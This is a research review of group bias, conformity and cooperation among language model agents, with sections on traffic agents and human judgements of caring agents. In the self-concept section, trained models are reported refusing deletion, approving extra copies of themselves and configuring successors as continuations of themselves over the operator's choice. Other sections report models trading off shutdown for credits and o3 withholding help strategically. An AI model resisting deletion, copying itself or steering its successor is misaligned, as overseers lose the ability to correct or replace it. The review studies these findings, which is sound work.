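| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other group | Groups favour themselves, but the out-group candidate was generous to the agent and the in-group candidate stingy |
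|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly vanished on every model when the log showed even splits, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. A fixed preference for one's own group would not produce this pattern, and more generosity alone could not cause the reversal. In the last column, an individual's record conflicts with the group's. Eleven of the OpenAI models, generally the stronger ones, preferred the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

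The scripts also explain why GPT-6 Astra looked impartial at first. In the live rounds it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents saw almost only even splits. When a script showed groups favouring themselves, Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own groups too. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

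Chen describes the history effect as conformity to the group's observed behaviour. For many models, however, the agent's own record was enough to produce the effect. GPT-4.1 showed a favouritism of 5.4 after seeing only its own past gifts and 5.8 after seeing only everyone else's. These agents may be continuing a pattern in the text, regardless of who produced it. Astra fits Chen's description better, because it showed a favouritism of 0.2 after seeing its own past favouritism and 5.0 after seeing that of others.

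Chen also tested why favouritism can persist after the labels disappear. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, had run agents from six model families through 500 turns under different conditions, including visible labels, and interpreted lasting favouritism as a group bias that ordinary audits miss. Chen disputes this interpretation because the agents might just remember who was in which group. When the candidates appeared under new names and without labels, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

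The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. On GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 points. On the nine stronger OpenAI models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried. Each result has a sample size of only four to eight societies, because agents that share a history are not independent observations.

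### Betrayal, repair and changing groups

Chen then extended the real histories with scripted events. In one branch, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the other members went along. Before these events, agents rated their identification with their own group well above their identification with the other group. Afterwards, agents on every model rated their identification with the other group higher.

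On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the victims also gave much less to in-group members who had taken no active part. They mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other group. When Chen added a neutral third group and charged three of ten points to switch groups, on 14 models at least 92% of victims paid to leave. On 13 models, no agent paid to leave if nothing had happened to it.

Stated loyalty was a poor guide to what agents would do. When the other group was the persecutor, no agent based on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it intended to leave its own group. Yet all of them took the paid exit when it was offered, and most went to the neutral group. They may have been escaping the conflict rather than rejecting their fellow members.

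Chen tried several ways to repair the damage after an agent's own group betrayed it. The table shows how strongly agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their own group fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended.

| What happened after the mistreatment | Favouritism towards own group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The offenders apologised | 6.1 |
| The offenders returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders | 9.3 |

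A reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, though on the strong models victims still gave the offenders almost nothing. Chen takes this as further evidence of conformity, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But a reprimand also improves the record of the members who had gone along with the mistreatment, whereas an apology improves only the two offenders' records. An agent that judged each member separately could therefore also respond best to a reprimand.

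Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well. Chen put agents into three groups with unequal wealth and offered each agent the chance to switch groups for free and keep its own wealth. Of 2,304 offers, agents based on eight models accepted none, and those based on six others accepted at most 10%. They usually explained that members of their group had returned their support. When the richest other group invited them, all the agents based on GPT-4o mini and 93% of those based on GPT-4o agreed to move, but at most 3% did on six other models.

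This resembles attachment, but it did not last when Chen's script moved agents to another group. On 14 of the 15 models, agents then favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with the old one. On Terra the gap was almost ten points, although most of its agents still said they preferred the old group. The agents' concern for strangers depended on current membership, as in the theories of group identity described earlier. Nobody punished the agents for leaving their group, whereas pupils in Akerlof and Kranton's example were punished for leaving theirs.

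### Factions among model families

In Chen's experiments, the groups were competing for points. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put labels on agents that shared a single goal. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open-weight models, such as Gemma and Qwen, and had them play two games:

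- **Leader Election:** In each round, every agent votes for a leader and sends a message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
- **Exclusion:** Agents vote to remove one another, and each removal needs about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a target size in time.

All the agents in a group succeeded or failed together, and none gained from electing or protecting a member of its own family. The prompt showed each agent everyone's true family, a shuffled set of families, or no families. The shuffled labels gave every agent a false description of itself, but agents rarely detected the error. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked falsely labelled models which family they belonged to, 78% of the answers repeated the false label.

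Del Giudice and colleagues looked for factions by linking agents that came to vote alike after contacting each other, then using an algorithm to sort the agents into clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched a given division of the agents, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match.

| Labels in the prompt | Division compared with the clusters | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
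| None | true families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True | true families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled | labels in the prompt | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled | true families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

Factions appeared in all 24 settings with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 without labels. Colour labels such as teal and coral had the same effect, so the reputations of the model families cannot fully explain the factions. Similarities in writing style cannot fully explain them either, because the clusters followed the shuffled labels much more closely than the true families.

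True labels reduced the average success rate from 96% to 81%. Labelled groups also needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, the units of text that language models produce. Success fell only from 100% to 96% in Leader Election with nine agents, but from 82.5% to 50% in Exclusion with twelve agents. The averages above leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where 8 of 100 unlabelled groups succeeded and no labelled group did.

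In a third task, groups elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Labels lowered the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve. In one run, an agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen model that had a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. Two Qwen agents then sent it the wrong answer, and it switched to that answer.

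An agent in these games gave up nothing of its own by supporting a candidate from its own family. Chen also found that labels had large effects when favouring one's own group required no sacrifice, so these results may not contradict Chen's finding that a label alone otherwise has little effect. The games also lasted many rounds, so agents that saw a few early votes along family lines could have imitated them.

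The comparison isn't exact, however. No agent gave anything up by casting its vote, but together the votes kept the group from reaching its goal. An agent that cared only about the group's success would have switched its vote to whichever candidate was closest to winning. Chen's costly version tests whether agents favour their group when doing so hurts them, not when it hurts a wider group they also belong to.

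The factions may have started as attempts to coordinate. When nothing else distinguishes the candidates, agents can use a shared label to choose whom to support, much as players in Hi-Lo can use the higher payoff to choose High. But this leads each family to a different candidate. In the twelve-agent games, agents with shuffled labels used words such as "team" and "count" more often than those with true labels. In one Exclusion game, an agent proposed removing a GPT model so that GPT would have two members left and the other families three each, even though all members of the group win together.

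The wording of Leader Election may also have encouraged rivalry. Agents were told that the leader would speak for the group and relay orders from humans, which could make the leader's family seem important. Exclusion had no such instruction, yet its factions were stronger. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the families from the agents and keeping that information in the software that manages the agents. They did not test whether factions would persist if each agent lost points for every extra round.

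### When the other group is human

If agents favour agents that share their label, they might also favour AI systems over people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents and payoff matrices like Tajfel's. Agents chose one of 13 columns, each setting the payoffs for two recipients. Column 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favoured the in-group. When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was between 6.5 and 7.1.

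| Out-group's loss for each point the in-group gains | Average column when the other group consists of agents | Average column when it consists of humans |
|---|---|---|
| about 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| about 0.5 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, and did so more strongly when this harmed the outsiders less, so they seem to have given some weight to the outsiders' losses. Weights alone don't easily explain the middle row. Each point taken from one recipient there goes to the other, so an agent that gave its own group even slightly more weight would choose column 1. The average of about 4 may reflect a preference for fairness as well as group bias, or a mixture of biased and unbiased agents.

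The bias disappeared when the agents knew that the other group was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that models absorb favouritism from human writing but also learn a norm of treating people fairly, which restrains the favouritism when they believe they are dealing with people. The bias returned when the agents were unsure whether the others were human, and agents online often cannot verify who they are dealing with.

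The agents could not keep any points themselves, so the experiment does not show whether they would treat people fairly if that left them with less. Chen's results also suggest that the bias between groups of agents might be much smaller if the allocators could keep points.

### Accepting wrong answers from one's own group

Favouritism can also affect what agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a one-sentence persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and a multiple-choice question. Each agent then saw answers from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, all old by the time of the study.

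When both other agents gave wrong answers, agents adopted the similar agent's answer more often than the dissimilar agent's, and this gap usually grew as the descriptions became more different. For GPT-4o on one set of difficult questions, it grew from 4 percentage points to 21. When the descriptions differed most, GPT-4o was right 87% of the time if the similar agent had the correct answer and 58% if the dissimilar agent did. It was right 53% of the time when both were wrong, so a correct answer from the dissimilar agent raised its accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

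The gap between similar and dissimilar agents was much smaller when only one other agent gave an answer. GPT-4o then adopted a wrong answer from a similar agent 38% of the time and from a dissimilar one 31% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a weak model, was easily misled by either, at 76% and 73%. Similarity therefore mattered most when an agent had to choose between two sources.

Unlike minimal labels, these descriptions can indicate expertise. A software engineer may have good reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question, and a model playing the engineer may reproduce that judgement. Hiding the descriptions removed most of the bias. Telling the model to judge answers on their merits and ignore any similarity worked better than two more elaborate procedures.

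Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoided the problem of expertise by including groups labelled only Blue and Green. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine kinds of task and showed each model the same wrong answer from seven others. The table gives the share of cases in which models abandoned their own judgement for the wrong answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
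|---|---|---|
| Seven agents without a group | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven members of the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Seven members of another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The figures for groups average over divisions by colour, by model family, and between AI systems and humans. Soffer and colleagues compare them with an older experiment on people, in which the corresponding shares were 32%, 58% and 8%, so group membership affected the models much less than it affected people. Models showed the most distrust when groups were labelled by colour, following only 4.2% of wrong answers from the other colour. They followed 11.8% of wrong answers from humans, which was not significantly different from the 13.3% for agents without a group. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that models do not treat humans as an ordinary out-group, although the models may also have assumed that participants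 without a label were human.

A correct answer from an outsider could make models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. When seven members of a model's own group were wrong and one outsider was right, models followed the wrong majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% without the outsider. Asking the models to reason first removed this effect and made most of the other group effects too small to distinguish from chance.

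Reasoning may help less when there is no correct answer. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had one of the largest history effects in Chen's costly version, at 7.2 points.

### Attachment, imitation or conformity

An agent attached to its group would give extra weight to the members' payoffs and keep doing so when circumstances changed. Some of Chen's results look like attachment, especially when models refused free offers to join a richer group. But the same models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, and after a move they gave their points to strangers with a new label. Ratings of identification are weak evidence of attachment because they sometimes conflicted with the agents' choices.

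A second explanation is that models imitate the favouritism in the human writing they are trained on. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are", and found biases similar to those of people. In a commentary on this study, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) says the biases probably come from the training data. Imitation would explain why labels matter most when agents lose nothing by favouring their own group. It would also explain why, in Chen's experiment, deleting a sentence that told agents they received nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter.

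Models may also recognise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B declined to divide anything by group in 10 to 24% of attempts when it had no assigned personality, and in under 5% when it had one. In the replies that did divide the points, favouritism was modest. Such a large change in refusal rate between prompts can distort comparisons, because the remaining replies may come from the conditions in which the model was least likely to recognise the experiment.

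Chen argues that an agent reciting the theory of minimal groups would not favour the out-group just because it had watched its own group do so. This counts against recitation, but the agent could still be imitating human writing in a broader sense. Human writing often describes people following local custom, so a model could have learned to conform from the same texts that taught it favouritism. Imitation and conformity can both be true explanations, because imitation explains where a tendency comes from and conformity explains what triggers it.

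Conformity explains more of Chen's results than attachment does, including Astra's change from even splits to favouritism. It does not explain why a label alone still moved about two points in the costly version when agents had no history to follow, or why Claude Opus 5.5 copied favouritism towards outsiders but hardly any towards its own group. Opus may have learned a norm against favouring its own group, similar to the norm of fairness to humans that Wang and colleagues propose.

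If conformity is the main cause, the first few rounds could strongly affect later ones. Chen's live societies each contained copies of a single model, so Astra's agents never met an agent that favoured its own group. In a society with several models, a few biased agents might start favouritism among agents that would otherwise split everything evenly, or a few impartial agents might prevent it.

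## Language model agents told to care or told who they face

An agent in a labelled group can imitate the other members. To see how language models behave without group members to imitate, researchers have told agents to care about others, trained them to do so, or told them that the other player is a copy of themselves.

### Instructions to care

A prompt can give a model a social preference with an instruction such as "Prioritize collective welfare". The effect is less predictable than that of an altruism weight. An agent with a fixed w would make the same choices if every payoff were multiplied by the same number, but *More at Stake* (2026) found that the scale of the payoffs changed how models responded to instructions. When no payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when playing a selfish character than a cooperative one. At larger stakes,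 Claude and Gemini cooperated more when playing the cooperative character.

Models may also ignore a moral reason to cooperate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed social dilemmas in stories with a clear moral choice, and models often failed to make that choice when it lowered their payoff. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models had a cooperative objective but still withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used bargaining terms such as "leverage" 373 times in its private reasoning, which suggests it withheld help deliberately.

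Some studies from 2025 attributed such failures to cooperate to reasoning. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game without being given a goal. Agents could join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Agents based on Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens and those based on GPT-4o contributed 13.7, but those based on o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed only 5.4. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated much less in a one-shot game when it reasoned step by step.

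More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation, however. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. Defecting is the right choice there for a model that interprets its task as earning points.

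### Training a preference into a model

Fine-tuning can reward a model for acting on a stated preference. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and exploiting a cooperator 4 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. They compared three main rewards:

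- **Selfish:** the model's own payoff.
- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both payoffs, equivalent to w = 1.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and otherwise zero.

The model learned to defect when trained with the selfish reward and to cooperate when trained with either moral reward. Models that had first learned to be selfish could largely unlearn that behavior when trained with a moral reward.

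Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other games. The deontological models almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected, so their rule carried over. The utilitarian models cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where reaching the highest total required defection. They had learned to cooperate habitually rather than to maximise the total. In the training game, cooperating always raised the total by 2, so the models never needed to compare payoffs.

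The models' learned habit may itself depend partly on how the choices are labelled. Tennant and colleagues called the choices "action1" and "action2" in training and "action3" and "action4" in the main tests. In both sets, the lower number meant cooperation. When they swapped the meanings of the training labels, the models' behaviour changed. The models also tended to follow their learned pattern in unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no payoffs.

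*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the preference generalised. *Pedagogical Games* reports better evidence, from a model that was fine-tuned only on numerical games and then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction occurred after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on two-player reciprocity games, perhaps because a model can do well in a two-player game just by responding to its partner's last move.

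In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices calculated from either a selfish utility function or that of Alger and Weibull's moralists. The utility function defines the intended preference explicitly, but the training data contain only the choices that follow from it in particular games.

### Playing against one's own name

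A prompt can change how a model's partner is described without changing the model's goal. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or a model with their own name. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. Each point contributed therefore lowered the giver's total by 0.2 and raised the partner's by 0.8, so an altruist with w above 1/4 would contribute everything.

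The prompt told each player to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, so any prompt that named a model as its own opponent misled it. In the first study, the models received the rules again every round and explained their reasoning before contributing. A second study reworded the prompts and did not repeat the rules or ask for reasoning. The table shows how much naming changed the average contribution when both players had the same instruction, based on 100 games per condition.

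| Model | Collective, first study | Collective, second study | Selfish, first study | Selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

When neither player had an instruction, naming changed the average by about half a point at most.

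The increase under selfish prompts would make sense if models expected their double to choose as they did, because two players who contribute everything get 16 points each per round, compared with 10 if they contribute nothing. But that expectation would not explain why models with collective prompts contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection, though the models seldom mentioned playing against themselves. Sonnet 4 sometimes reacted to the repetition instead, for example by noting the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent's name.

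The order of the prompts may also have mattered. The anonymous version began with the instruction to be collective or selfish, while the named version began with the opponent's name. If the instruction had less influence when it came second, collective players would contribute less, selfish players would contribute more, and players without an instruction would hardly change, which matches the first study. The second study used the same order but found much smaller effects, so order cannot be the whole explanation.

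In a third study, four real copies of one model played together, with the prompts worded as in the second study. For each point contributed, the giver now lost 0.6 and the others gained 1.2 in total, so a player would contribute everything only if w was above 1/2. The players were copies in both conditions, and only the description changed. Under collective prompts, naming raised contributions by up to 2.5 points in some rounds for Sonnet 4 and up to 1.5 for Llama 4, and Qwen3 contributed more in the first five rounds. Under selfish prompts, naming led Qwen3 to contribute up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 to contribute less, while Sonnet 4 showed no significant change. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any prompt.

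Long and Teplica's results show that a name can affect cooperation, but the direction depends on the model, the wording and the game.

### Knowing that the other player thinks alike

A model told that its partner has the same name could infer many things about that partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead told models how similarly the other player reasoned, on a scale from 0 to 100%. In their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a model expects its partner to reason as it does, and so make the same choice, with probability b, and otherwise to defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting a payoff of 1, so the model should cooperate if b is above 1/2.

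Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all above that. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation, which lowered the calculated threshold to 20% or 10%, three models almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10 to 30%.

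Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not affect what the other agent does. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoffs and rarely the total. This is only weak evidence that they did not care about the total, because the prompt told them to maximise their own points.

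For two players, the equilibrium condition that Kundu and colleagues propose has the same form as the moralists' utility in Alger and Weibull's theory, with the probability b in place of the moral weight. A model's choices in one game therefore cannot show whether it expects its partner to choose as it does or is following a moral rule. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the similarity score, because a model following a rule that ignores similarity would not change its choices.

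Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more when similarity scores were high, even when the prompt said that the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. The word "similar" may itself have made them more cooperative.

Expected behaviour still seems to matter more for cooperation than identity does. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself when the other player's choices matched its own.

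Models may also cooperate more when they actually are similar. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models and found that models with more similar internal representations cooperated more. But its games included guessing a word from a partner's hint, and similar models may just be better at guessing what the other means.

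### Training a model's idea of itself

Whether a copy of a model counts as someone else depends on what the model takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights (the numbers learned in training), their running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each set of 1,200 training dialogues covered what "I" refers to and when it ends, but contained no wishes or plans.

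Hao and Ho then described a deployment identical to the model's own and asked the model whether it was the same self. They also asked it to approve two proposals. One would shut down the current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a replacement. The other would make an extra copy that the task didn't need.

| Trained to identify with | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself |
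|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Models that identified with something that can be copied treated one instance as dispensable, as long as what they identified with continued elsewhere. Models that identified with their weights refused deletion 45 percentage points more often than untrained models when it would remove every copy of those weights, but they usually accepted it when an identical deployment would remain.

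The models were trained on what counts as the same self, so their answers about identity partly repeat that training. Their preference for making more copies is more surprising, because they weren't trained to make copies. This preference could also put a model in conflict with its operator. When models could configure a more capable successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48% of answers. Untrained models did so in 4% and usually chose a successor that followed the operator. All of these choices were hypothetical, and no model played a game in which it had to give something up to cooperate.

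### Three reasons to cooperate with a copy

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, discuss incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training runs, often in ways that did not maximise an individual instance's chance of completing its task. A model might do this because it cares about the copies, because it expects them to choose as it does, or because it counts them as itself. Counting copies as itself goes further than team reasoning, in which separate members pursue one objective. The table shows what each motive would lead to if it were the model's only motive besides self-interest.

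| Situation | Cares about the copy | Expects the copy to choose alike | Counts the copy as itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| It divides credits with a copy that has no choice to make | gives some up if the copy gains enough | keeps them | takes the larger total |
| It plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger that chooses alike | defects | cooperates | defects |
| It can gain a little by letting the copy shut down | refuses | accepts | accepts |
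| The copy gains a lot if it shuts down itself | accepts only if the gain matters more than its own survival | refuses | accepts |

Za and colleagues' comparison covers the second row, and Perrault and Wilder's environment covers the others. In that environment, each model instance pays 10 credits per round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses how much it and another instance will earn. The other instance is never shown the question or the decision, so the model has no reason to be generous in the hope that the other will choose the same way.

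GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its "continuation" and for a "fork" as highly as its own, and the prompt's descriptions of the two differed only in that word. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It also often let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits. Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference between the two words to concern that depends on closeness. But Sol's willingness to lose either itself or its continuation fits the last column better, because an agent that cared about the continuation as someone else would be reluctant to end it for 100 credits.

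Claude Fable 5.1 behaved more like an agent that cares about others, whether or not they were copies of it. It valued credits for nearly every other model as highly as its own. It accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running, but refused to let the other model shut down. It was less protective of a model that spent spare credits on video games. Its behaviour hardly changed when its decisions were made public. Sol became more generous with credits when its decisions were public, which suggests it was partly concerned with its reputation.

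Fable favoured its copies only when the prompt described a repeated evaluation that measured the average credits "a model" obtained. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as coordination with predictable partners. Fable may instead have treated its copies' credits as counting towards its own score.

The credits were fictional, and Perrault and Wilder warn that changing the framing can greatly alter how current models behave. Hao and Ho's models would allow a more controlled test, because training changed only what the models identify with. If counting a copy as oneself is a separate motive, models trained to identify with their weights should become more willing to let either copy shut down, but no more cooperative with a stranger that makes the same choices.

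## Machines that weigh the interests of people

Outside such experiments, an artificial agent that shares a road or a market with people can make them lose time and money, and people respond to how it treats them.

### Estimating drivers' concern for others

A car that needs to merge into dense traffic has to guess whether the next driver will let it in. Schwarting and colleagues tested a way of making this guess on recordings of 92 merges on a US highway. Their program first learned from the recordings what drivers value, such as making progress and keeping a distance from other cars. It then worked as follows:

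1. For a range of social value orientation angles, it calculated the path that a driver with each angle would take if all the cars responded to one another in the best way.
2. It compared these paths with the driver's actual path so far and picked the angle that fitted best.
3. It used that angle to predict where the driver would go next, and updated the angle as the car moved.

| Assumption about other drivers | Squared error in predicted position (first row = 1) |
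|---|---|
| They keep to their lanes and react to nobody | 1.00 |
| They react and are selfish | 0.95 |
| They react and have one fixed angle each | 0.82 |
| They react and their angles can change during the merge | 0.75 |

Schwarting and colleagues report a 25% gain in accuracy over the model in the first row. Estimating each driver's angle reduced the error by about 20% compared with a model of selfish drivers who react to one another.

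The angles may not measure a lasting concern for others. In one merge, a driver appeared selfish, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the rest, perhaps only because their lane was about to end. The study's left turns across oncoming traffic were all simulated. In them, the automated car waited for two selfish cars to pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one that slowed down.

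### Cars that count other people's delay

More recent studies give the concern for others to the car itself. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. Human drivers first settled on their routes over 300 simulated days. Automated cars then replaced 40% of them and learned new routes by trial and error, each with this reward:

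reward = −(own travel time) − w × (total delay caused to everyone else)

The researchers reran the day without a given car to find the delay it caused. The table compares average travel times with those before automation.

| w | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

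A small weight on others' delay helped human drivers without making the automated cars worse off. Psarou and colleagues say that the cars gained too, but the gain was only 0.05 percentage points, much smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between runs. At a weight of w = 0.2, the cars gave up much more and human drivers gained little, so the average trip was no shorter than with selfish cars.

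In theory, when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, total delay keeps falling until w reaches 1. The simulated people stopped adjusting their routes once the automated cars arrived, so they cannot have moved onto the roads those cars left. Brown's altruists could make traffic worse because selfish drivers did exactly that. The problem here may lie in learning. Removing one car slightly changes many other trips, so a higher weight may add more noise than useful information to the reward. Real drivers would keep adjusting their routes, which could change all the figures in the table.

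An owner may still prefer a selfish car. When Psarou and colleagues gave w = 0.1 only to the tenth of automated cars whose routes affected traffic most, those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. Some of this gap may be due to where the chosen cars were driving. When the researchers chose a tenth of the cars at random, those cars' trips became 3.5% shorter and the selfish cars' trips 3.8% shorter, but human drivers hardly benefited.

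Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, studied a centrally coordinated fleet of autonomous vehicles in a simpler model with two routes. Human drivers either gained or systematically lost, depending on the fleet's goal. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models a traffic bottleneck and represents how each vehicle weighs its own delay against the delay it causes others as an angle, called its social value orientation. The model also allows some human drivers to be mildly spiteful.

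None of these traffic models included real drivers. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) found that developers also rely mostly on simulation to test cars that predict how nearby drivers will react. Researchers had tried one of the most influential designs with eight participants. In one of the most thorough studies, 24 participants each met the car only three times.

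### How people judge caring agents

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) recruited 501 people to play a game called Coins with artificial partners that differed in their concern for others. Two players of different colours walk around a small room and earn a point for each coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so an altruist with w above 1/2 would leave that coin.

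The agents were trained by reinforcement learning with a target angle of either 0 degrees (selfish) or 45 degrees (prosocial). The selfish agents learned to take every coin they could, while the prosocial ones mostly left the other player's coins alone. Half the agents of each kind made random moves half the time, which made them look less competent.

In the first study, 101 people played all four kinds of agent for real money. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and preferred them as partners. They also tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. This effect remained after McKee and colleagues took players' scores into account, so it was not only because a clumsy selfish partner takes fewer of your coins. A second study with 99 people gave similar results.

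In a third study, 301 people each played with one agent and then chose whether to play again with it or play alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth on a five-point scale was associated with 2.1 times the odds of choosing the agent, enough to raise a 50% chance to 68%. Perceived competence made no significant difference. Ratings of warmth and competence together predicted the choice better than the player's score did. However, the researchers randomly assigned the agents but not the ratings, so people may have rated an agent as warm because they already liked playing with it.

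Being liked did not protect the prosocial agents from exploitation. Some players admitted taking the agents' coins because it was easy, and said they felt bad about it. Players described the selfish agents angrily, and one wanted to delete the agent from the game.

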